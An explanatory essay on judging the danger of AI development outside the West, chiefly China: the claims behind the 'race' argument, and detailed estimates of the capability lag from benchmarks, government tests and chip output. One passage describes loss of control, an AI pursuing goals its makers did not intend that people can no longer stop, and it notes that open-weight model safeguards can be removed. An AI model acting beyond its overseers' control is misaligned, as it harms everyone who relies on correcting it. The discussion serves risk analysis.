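# How AI risk from countries outside the West is assessed

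## What is being judged, and the parts of the judgement

A common argument against limits on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States is that if America slows down, China will get ahead. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, agreed with this argument in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, where he put it as "if we slow ourselves down, China will just jump ahead and beat us". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, used it against a moratorium on AI development in September 2026, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump's version, "whoever wins AI wins". All of these rest on a judgement about how dangerous AI development is in a country outside the West.

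The sentence about China contains at least five claims, and any one of them could be false while the others hold:

1. There is a "there": a level of AI that developers can reach fairly soon and that changes who holds power.
2. China is able to reach it, and is close enough behind to arrive first if America slows.
3. China wants to reach it.
4. China would keep up its speed if America slowed.
5. A Chinese arrival would be worse than an American one, by enough to justify the risks of hurrying.

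Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find a similar set of assumptions behind the case for racing, and they accept most of them for the sake of argument before disputing the conclusion. Other critics dispute individual claims. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the claim that China would keep up its speed. If Chinese developers make part of their progress by following American ones, a US slowdown would slow them too. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead on, by how much and for how long. He also asks why anyone assumes that the winner would still control an AI powerful enough to decide the contest.

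### Races and arms races

An AI race is a competition in which each side wants to reach a level of AI capability before the other. It therefore needs a finishing line and at least two competitors who want to cross it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is no such thing as a GDP race, because no size of economy ends the contest. The only finishing line they can find for AI is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. As for the competitors, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who thinks that the race between the United States and China began as a fiction, and that the real one is between mostly American companies.

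An arms race is narrower. Rival states build up military power in response to each other, and can do so for decades without anyone winning. Politicians use the two terms interchangeably. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". The choice of term affects policy, because secrecy and military spending look like natural answers to an arms race, but much less so to a competition between companies to sell the best coding assistant.

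There may also be more than one contest. Chhabra (2025), in testimony to the US Senate, described both a competition to build the best models and another over whose AI the rest of the world uses. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a study from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, argues that only the United States and China are in a contest where coming first is what counts. Other states can get AI good enough for their purposes without building the best models.

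### The technical terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, so a follower that matches last year's frontier model has not caught up. The capability lag is the time between a leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching the same level.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain. Writers disagree about how capable an AI must be to count as AGI, and so about when it has been reached. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AGI to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's earlier paper requires it to do so on all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues note that a few people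 think AGI is already here.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, so governments can withhold it more easily than ideas. Export controls are legal limits on selling these chips, and the equipment for making them, to certain countries. According to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026), the American ban on chip sales was originally meant to stop Beijing and its military from building cutting-edge AI with American technology. The limits change with policy. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January 2026 the American chip company Nvidia could legally export its H200 chip to China, but offered its more advanced Blackwell chips only to customers in the United States and allied nations.

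An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot take it back after release, and users can remove its safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful uses.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chhabra describes it as a way for Chinese developers to make up for their shortage of compute. ChinaTalk prefers a wider term, "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Drafting includes distillation, buying training data months later at a fraction of the price, copying methods others have already shown to work, and theft.

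### Which countries are "outside the West"

The West is a political label with no agreed border. It usually includes the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the EU states, Australia and New Zealand. Treating every other country as outside the West puts China, Russia and Iran in the same group as Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Israel and Singapore.

"Countries outside the West" is close to useless as a category of risk. Japan and South Korea are democracies and military allies of the United States. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the danger people associate with it is mostly a war over the island. Israel's armed forces already use AI to select targets, so it would be strange to leave Israel out of a judgement of military AI because it is a friendly country. Singapore works closely with both Washington and Beijing.

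Writers who need a more precise division than West and non-West use other ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) divides the world into democratic and authoritarian states. It proposes pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. Companies in the democracies would coordinate first, and democratic governments would then try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Nvidia's sales policy separates allies of the United States from everyone else, while Späth separates the United States and China from everyone else. The first two divisions put Japan with the United States, but Späth's puts it with France and Brazil, among the states that depend on others for some part of their AI.

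Most of the literature is about China, partly for good reasons. Späth argues that only the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to everything advanced AI requires, from chips to data centres to models, however much other states spend. Research on AI and war has concentrated on the great powers because a confrontation between nuclear-armed states seems the most likely route to catastrophe. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think the field has taken that ranking of risks for granted. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, so the ambition is widespread, though a programme that aims at AGI may be nowhere near achieving it.

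### The parts of the judgement

Assessing how dangerous a country's AI is involves six questions. Each has an answer that sounds reassuring by itself but leaves something out.

| Part | Question | Why a reassuring answer is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Present capability | What can the country's best models do now? | A follower reaches the same abilities later |
| Future capability | Will the gap close, hold or widen? | A widening gap still leaves the follower improving |
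| Intent | Do its government and developers want to lead, or to dominate? | Accidents and misuse by outsiders need no such wish |
| Care | How well do its developers test and safeguard their models? | One careless developer can undo the caution of the rest |
| Spread to others | Who else can use the models, and for what? | Tightly held models can still serve the state that holds them |
| Military use | What do its armed forces do with AI? | Civilian models can do harm as well |

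The temptation to stop at one reassuring answer has some arithmetic behind it. Kempkey and colleagues model the harm from catastrophic terrorism as a product:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

A country's AI can cause harm along several paths, and the harms add up. Along any one path, the risk is a product of factors, so if one factor is near zero, the risk from that path is too. But another path may not depend on that factor at all. A China with no wish to lead could therefore still pose a danger along other paths.

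Suppose a developer has no wish to lead and trails the frontier by about seven months, roughly the average lag for Chinese models that ChinaTalk cites from the research institute Epoch AI. The danger that this developer will help its government dominate others is small, because it has neither the intent nor the lead. Now suppose it releases an open-weight model that can help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. The people who misuse the model need not share the developer's aims or live in its country. The lag also protects less against misuse than against domination, because domination depends on *relative* capability, while misuse depends on *absolute* capability, meaning whether the model is good enough for the job. A seven-month lag delays the danger of misuse by seven months, which defenders can use to prepare.

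Some low values greatly reduce the total risk. Kempkey and colleagues make all their pathways conditional on smaller states and armed groups obtaining highly capable AI. If that AI spreads slowly, every danger they describe shrinks or arrives later. Kempkey and colleagues also warn against treating the pathways as independent. The true risk is higher than the sum of the separate risks when two pathways reinforce each other, and an analyst can count the same danger twice when pathways share a cause, such as the spread of capable models.

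### Three dangers that the debate merges

Rendall and colleagues separate three things that can go wrong in a race to superintelligence: a rival gets there first, the race starts a war, or humans lose control of the AI. People who talk about "the China threat" tend to treat these as one risk, although the AI's country of origin matters differently for each.

"China will get there first" refers to the danger of being dominated by a rival, which depends almost entirely on who wins. Washington would not react to a Japanese lead as it would to a Chinese one. The danger also depends on whether a lead in AI can become a decisive advantage, which is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and others expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. An American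 victory could also endanger Americans, because a would-be dictator at home could use a monopoly on superintelligence to take power.

War depends on the relationship between two states, and the state leading in AI contributes to it as much as the one following. In a security dilemma like this, one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The closer America came to a decisive advantage, the more reason Beijing would have to strike before it was too late. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side could enter a crisis believing that it would win. Geography matters too, because so many advanced chips come from Taiwan, whose status China disputes. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that war would break out: political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear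 power over a research programme.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and that people can no longer stop it. Clark (2025), also of Anthropic, told a US House committee about a related distinction, between people misusing AI and AI doing things its creators never intended. An AI out of control is no safer if its developer is American. The country of origin matters only indirectly, through how careful its developers are, how many of them are close to the frontier, and whether anyone would notice a problem in time. If many developers can each go ahead alone, the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everyone.

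No state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so even enemies have a reason to share what they know about safety. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but it had no comparable reason to help the Soviets build better missiles.

Because the three dangers are distinct, a policy can reduce one and increase another. Rendall and colleagues think that racing does this, because it is meant to prevent domination but makes both war and loss of control more likely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is the best-known case for racing, argued the reverse, that a comfortable lead would let America spend some of its time on safety. That works only if the leader does so. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes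 a mathematical model of a two-player race that treats the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control as separate quantities, and allows the harm to be larger than the value of winning. Combining the two into a single "threat" makes it impossible to compare them.

### Two ways to get it wrong

Threat inflation means presenting a rival as more capable or more hostile than the evidence supports. Dismissal is the opposite error, setting a danger aside without evidence that it is small. Both are errors in handling evidence, regardless of what happens later. For example, a forecast that China will lead in AI could come true and still have been inflated, if the evidence didn't support it at the time. During the Cold War, some estimates of Soviet strength were too high and others were too low.

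Either error, inflating the threat or dismissing it, can affect any part of the judgement. A writer inflates the threat by treating a government's announced ambition as proof of what its laboratories can do, or by treating every commercial model as a weapon. Concluding that China is harmless because it is behind is a form of dismissal. Rendall and colleagues see a subtler form in Fearon's question of how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. They reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

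Nearly everyone who speaks on the subject has a motive, which is a good reason to check their claims, though the claims may still be true. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, which stands to profit. The Chinese experts in Qi's article, who were speaking to a state newspaper, see the whole American debate, including calls for a slowdown, as an effort to contain China.

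Both errors are easiest to make when judging intent. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* observes that Beijing's internal deliberations are closed to outsiders, so scholars have to infer what it wants from public statements and successive revisions of its rules. If Chinese leaders seldom speak of AGI, one reader will conclude that they don't want it and another that they are hiding that they do, and neither can tell from the silence alone who is right.

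## How far behind Chinese models are

Present capability is the most quantified part of the judgement, but estimates vary. In October 2026 a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing put China two to three months behind the United States, while a technology magazine later warned of a lag of up to nine months. The difference matters for policy because, under Amodei's pacing proposal, the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead they would need to accept a slowdown, and says nobody had a clear answer.

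Much of the disagreement comes from which tests people use and how they turn scores into months.

### From scores to months

Testers score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. These scores don't measure time, so an analyst who wants to express a lag in months also needs a record of the leader's scores over time. Analysts commonly convert scores into months in one of two ways.

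One way to measure the lag is matching, which compares the release date of the follower's best model with those of the American leaders that scored just below and just above it. For example, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.33 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on it. The American leaders on either side of Kimi K3 are GPT-5.3 Codex (156.22, released on 5 February 2026) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55, released on 5 March). The lag is 4.4 months counting from GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model to score higher than Kimi K3, or 5.3 months counting from GPT-5.3 Codex, the last leader to score lower.

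The other way is to divide the gap in points by the speed at which the leader gains points:

lag in months = score gap ÷ points gained per year × 12

When Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top American score, 162.48, so the gap was 5.15 points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the gap again comes to 4.4 months.

The two methods won't always agree so well. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026 with a score of 149.24. It was at least 8.5 months behind by matching and 10.7 months behind by the slope. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro, with a score of 161.71, one day earlier. Measured against the previous leader, the slope estimate would have been 8.0 months, so the OpenAI release alone added 2.7 months to the estimated lag.

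When the lag is measured by matching, it grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind when it came out. By 1 September no other Chinese model had beaten it, and the lag had grown to 5.9 months. An average over many days therefore tends to be longer than the lag on release day.

The scores are also too uncertain for anyone to estimate a single model's lag to the nearest week. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.74 to 159.70. The model would be 7.1 months behind at the bottom of that range and 2.8 months behind at the top, before allowing for any error in the American scores.

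All of these figures are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) contrasts this with a forward-looking lag, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The backward-looking lag for Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months. The forward-looking lag was about 11 months, based on the trend for Chinese models as a whole and measured to the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Because the forward-looking lag depends on a forecast, it is reasonable to quote the backward-looking one, as most people do, but that figure can't be used to predict when China will have today's best American capabilities.

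### Four months or seven

An Epoch AI study of open-weight models shows how much it matters how models are compared. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the best model of any kind. The best open-weight models in that period were Chinese. The average gap was 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11), which Epoch AI reported as a lag of four months.

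If scores rise 15 points a year, an eight-point gap is a lag of 6.4 months, and at 14 points a year it is 6.9 months. Epoch AI's estimate of four months is lower because its matching rule favors the follower. Its researchers resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. They counted an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it scored higher than an older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. When they required the open-weight model's central score to be higher than the older leader's, the lag rose to six months, close to the figures calculated from the yearly rise in scores.

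Four months is the shortest lag the data allow, based on the most recent leading model that this model might have equalled. Six months is the relevant figure for what most readers want to know.

Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China covers a longer period. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of its index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. For each day, the analysts calculated how long it had been since the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag reached its 14-month maximum in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

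The seven-month and four-month figures come from studies that use different rules, and the rule in the open-weight study produces shorter lags, so the difference doesn't show that China has nearly halved its lag. The newest models in the US-China series also date from December 2025. Epoch AI remarked there that no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3 of April 2025, but several have done so since.

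### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs its own tests on Chinese models. In a May 2026 report, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It tested the model on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

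To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from exam research called item response theory. Suppose that a group of students sit papers of different difficulty. Someone who passes only easy questions is probably weaker than someone who passes hard ones, even if both get the same percentage. The method estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together, choosing the values that best predict who got what right. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

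p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's capability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has an even chance. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight, and then plotted capability against release date to compare the American and Chinese frontiers.

CAISI scores models' capability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means its odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high, so on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

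The size of the gap varied enormously from one test to another:

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics competition | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 44% | 78% |

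Two of these tests, PortBench and the semi-private puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, are not public, so developers had little or no opportunity to train on them. The gaps in the table are widest on these two tests. DeepSeek had reported, based on benchmarks it chose, that V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

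CAISI did not give a lag in months when it evaluated an earlier model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. It found that the model was the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking was close to the American models in mathematics and general knowledge, scoring 89.3% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro against 89.8% for GPT-5. In software engineering, it solved 56.2% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, while Claude Opus 4 solved 66.7%. Claude Opus 4 was then more than five months old, so the lag in software engineering was longer than five months.

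The third report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. It found GLM-5.2's overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. On cyber tests, CAISI estimated a lag of about four months, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated four to seven. Z.ai had said the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, significantly below the older Claude Opus 4.6 and no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

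### What a gap of 2.7% means

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes the survey's statement that the gap had "effectively closed". Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) identifies the American model as Claude Opus 4.6, with 1,503 points, and the Chinese one as Dola-Seed-2.0.

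The points come from an arena, a website where people type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, using a system named after Arpad Elo. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the chance that A wins is

P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503, so a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points. With a 40-point lead, the chance that voters prefer the best American model to the best Chinese one is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−40/400)), or 56%. That is a small but real advantage, which the 2.7% figure describes poorly.

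The percentage gap between two ratings means nothing, because the formula uses only the difference in points. If the arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the chance of winning would stay at 56%, but the gap would shrink from 2.7% to 1.6%. CAISI's scale works the same way, with 400 points for a tenfold change in the odds. On that scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rating is 37% below GPT-5.5's. The 37% can't be compared with the arena's 2.7%, because the scales have different starting points and are based on different tests.

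A 56% win rate can easily coexist with an eight-month lag, because a new model can be far better at difficult work while arena voters barely notice the difference. Most people bring everyday requests to an arena, and on those a model from last year may do as well as today's best. Some votes also go to the friendlier or better-formatted answer. CAISI's programming tasks are harder, and friendliness doesn't raise a model's score.

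Arena ratings can be roughly converted into months. According to Caixin Global's summary, DeepSeek-R1 had 1,400 points in February 2025, 0.4% behind OpenAI's o1, which puts o1 at about 1,406. Thirteen months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503. The American rating therefore rose by about 97 points, or 7.5 a month, and at that rate a 40-point gap takes more than five months to cover. Two readings are a very weak basis for a trend, but on this estimate the same 40-point gap can be described as either "effectively closed" or "about five months behind".

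### Whether to trust the tests

CAISI has a conflict of interest. It is part of the Department of Commerce, which writes the rules on selling chips to China, and a report that Chinese models are far behind suggests that those rules are working. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI likely has its own political agenda. The article contrasts CAISI's chart, in which the gap widens over time, with one from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, in which the gap stays about the same.

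CAISI did take some precautions. It says it chose its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty set-up. Its reports include findings that an agency trying to belittle China would have left out, such as that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Its later report on GLM-5.2 also implies a shorter lag than its report on V4 Pro.

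A better answer to the objection is to compare CAISI's results with those of Epoch AI, which is not part of any government and whose September 2026 scores cover the same models. The gaps below are given as ranges because they can be counted from either the first leading American model that scored higher than the Chinese model or the last one that the Chinese model had equalled.

| Chinese model | Released (2026) | Epoch AI score | Lag on Epoch AI's scores | Lag according to CAISI |
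|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | 5.0–6.4 months | no report |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.2 | 8.5–10.4 months | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.0 | 6.9–8.3 months | about 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 4.4–5.3 months | no report |

Epoch AI's scores imply a slightly longer lag for both models that CAISI tested, so the comparison gives no sign that CAISI exaggerated the lag to make China look bad. But the table also shows that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released four days before DeepSeek's V4 Pro, scores higher on Epoch AI's index and has a lag more than three months shorter. CAISI claimed only that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Its test of V4 Pro was therefore not enough to conclude that China is eight months behind. These comparisons also don't settle whether the gap is widening, since two sources can agree about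 a model's lag and disagree about the trend.

Another objection to all of these figures is that developers know which public tests they will be judged by and can train for them. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers tune more aggressively to the public ones, so it warns that its figures may understate the lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro's poor result on PortBench fits this explanation.

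A wider gap on private tests doesn't prove that Chinese developers tune their models to public ones, because private tests are often harder as well. Every leading model scores above 90% on the school mathematics problems in CAISI's set, which leaves almost no room for a gap, whether or not anyone has tuned for them. V4 Pro also did badly on CAISI's hacking puzzles, which are public, scoring an estimated 32% against 71% for GPT-5.5. Difficulty must explain part of the gap, but nobody has separated its effect from that of tuning. American developers are tempted to tune too, so tuning distorts the measured lag only if developers in one country do more of it.

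Choosing which results to publish has a similar effect and is easier to see. Moonshot AI reported Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or work with software tools, and none seriously tested mathematics. In Epoch AI's preliminary results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

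Even independent indexes can disagree about the gap by a factor of three or more. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. More than half the weight of Artificial Analysis's index was on short programming problems and tasks for AI agents (models that carry out a series of steps by themselves), areas where Chinese developers have concentrated. Epoch AI estimates from the data how hard and how informative each benchmark is. Its index seems better for judging general capability, though someone choosing a coding assistant might well prefer Artificial Analysis's.

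### Models nobody outside has seen

Every measurement so far covers only models that outsiders can test. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said of China that it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good". He thought it was arrogant for Americans to assume otherwise.

He is right that released models can't rule this out. CAISI tests Chinese models by downloading them, so it will never find one that a laboratory or an army has kept to itself. But American companies keep models back as well, and what matters is which side does so for longer. If "delay" means the time between finishing a model and releasing it, then

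true lag = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay

Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article in a newsletter on AI research, estimates that Z.ai probably releases its models within days, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. It also says the two American companies very likely have far better unreleased models than Z.ai and Moonshot AI do. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. If that delay were typical of American companies, and the Chinese delay were only a few days, Kimi K3's lag of 4.4 months would really be closer to six months.

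Stamos's possibility would eliminate the lag only if a Chinese developer held back its best model for at least four months longer than American developers hold back theirs. Commercial developers have little reason to do that when they compete for users by releasing models quickly. A secret government project might have a reason, but it would still need the chips. Pukar Hamal, who runs the company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks both the most advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. In the record since 2023, no Chinese release has taken the lead on Epoch AI's index. If Chinese laboratories had unreleased superior models, one might expect a company that needs customers to have released one by now.

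This evidence is indirect, and it is weakest for a military project whose managers never intended to release anything. Stamos raised the possibility of such a model but gave no evidence that one exists. Based on what is publicly known, counting hidden models would more likely lengthen the published lag than shorten it.

### The readings of late 2026

The gap appeared to reach a record low in October. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an analysis by Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm. He found that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 3%, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. China Daily repeated the figure four days later, so both articles rely on the same analysis.

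The 3% gap comes from a single benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. If a perfect score is 100, DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost about 14% more. Percentage gaps between scores also tend to shrink as both models approach the maximum, even when the weaker one stays the same number of months behind. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

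A later article, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave the opposite impression with its lag of "up to nine months". The lag may grow that long, but the figure is a projection, not a measurement. It starts from an estimate of three to six months, which Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had made for open-weight models in September. The rest is based on the assumption that tighter American rules on renting chips in other Asian countries and better defences against distillation will slow Chinese developers down.

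Tom's Hardware also gives scores from Artificial Analysis, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, got 47. That 28% gap is nine times the LiveBench figure. Artificial Analysis had just changed its method, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the tests it added, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Anthropic had also released a stronger model between the two comparisons. The comparisons use different Chinese models as well, and China Daily itself notes that some models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI scored above DeepSeek's on Artificial Analysis's tests.

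Zhang Yaqin, the dean who put the gap at two to three months, told China Daily that this was roughly one generation of models, but the article gives no method for the estimate. In the same article, Yu Xiaohui, the former president of a Chinese government research academy, said Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic capabilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use. CAISI had found much the same pattern.

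The most useful recent figure is a measurement by Epoch AI, reported by Tom's Hardware, that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. That is close to the average gap since 2023. The figure covers only one Chinese model, though, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may be closer to the frontier.

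## Whether the gap will close

A lag of six or seven months could shrink, hold or grow, depending mainly on Chinese developers' access to chips, electricity, researchers, data and money. Qian examines talent, electricity and data because Americans often cite them as reasons to expect China to catch up. She concludes that none will matter much in the short run, because they can't make up for China's shortage of advanced chips and memory. Much of her argument therefore depends on whether she is right about chips.

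### Chips and memory

A country's computing power is the number of its chips multiplied by the speed of each. The case for China catching up is that Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, can link large numbers of weaker chips into one system. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council and the State Department, accepts this in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 interview. He and his colleagues in government assumed that Huawei could combine its chips without any loss. But he argues that Huawei can't make enough of them.

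The first two rows below are McGuire's figures. The others are specifications that Tom's Hardware gave in November 2026 for Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, and Nvidia's, the Rubin R200. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in 2025 | 200,000–300,000 | 5 million | 17–25 times |
| Speed of best chip in 2025 | just below Nvidia's H100 of 2022 | about four times the H100 | about 4 times |
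| Speed of next chip | 2 petaflops | 35–50 petaflops | 18–25 times |
| Memory bandwidth of next chip | 4 terabytes a second | 19–22 terabytes a second | about 5 times |
| Memory capacity of next chip | 144 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes | 2 times |

Multiplying the first two rows gives Nvidia 67 to 100 times Huawei's output of computing power in 2025. That overstates Nvidia's lead, because not every chip it sells is its best. Huawei's output is also uncertain. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 chips, but others thought Huawei could make millions. Even if Huawei had made two million, Nvidia would still have produced ten times as much computing power.

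McGuire expected the gap to widen. Manufacturers improve chips largely by fitting more, smaller transistors onto them. Chinese factories are probably stuck at the older 7-nanometre generation because they can't buy the machines that print finer circuits. According to the two companies' published plans, Nvidia's 2027 chip would be 26 times as fast as Huawei's. If Nvidia made seven or eight million of these chips, Huawei would need to make about 200 million of its own to match them.

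McGuire calculated that Huawei would need 11 million wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. The calculation assumes that 30% of Huawei's chips work when they leave the factory, 75% of those survive packaging, and half of the production lines make AI chips instead of phone chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, produces 17 million wafers a year for all its customers.

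Huawei looks worst on speed. On memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, McGuire put Nvidia's future advantage at four to eight times. Even by that measure, Huawei would need 28 to 64 million chips, at least about 47 times the 600,000 it reportedly planned to make in 2026.

Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. McGuire pointed out that Washington had begun to allow sales of chips slightly better than China's best, which gave Nvidia a reason to exaggerate how good China's best was. McGuire worked on the issue for the administrations that ran the controls, so he has a reason to think they succeeded. But his forecast of chip speeds rests on Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans, and the specifications published a year later fit it.

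The best evidence against him is that a Chinese company has trained a strong model without Nvidia chips. In August 2025, Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips and failed. Less than a year later, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). LongCat reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, but OpenRouter ranks models by usage, so a cheap one can do well there without being near the frontier. LongCat therefore shows that Chinese chips can train a useful model, but not that China has enough of them to train the best one.

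The gap in chips already installed is smaller than the gap in production. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay from November 2026, puts the United States' computing capacity at about seven times China's. Chinese companies have had access to more computing capacity than Huawei's output alone would allow because they bought, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips. If those supplies end, the sevenfold gap should grow.

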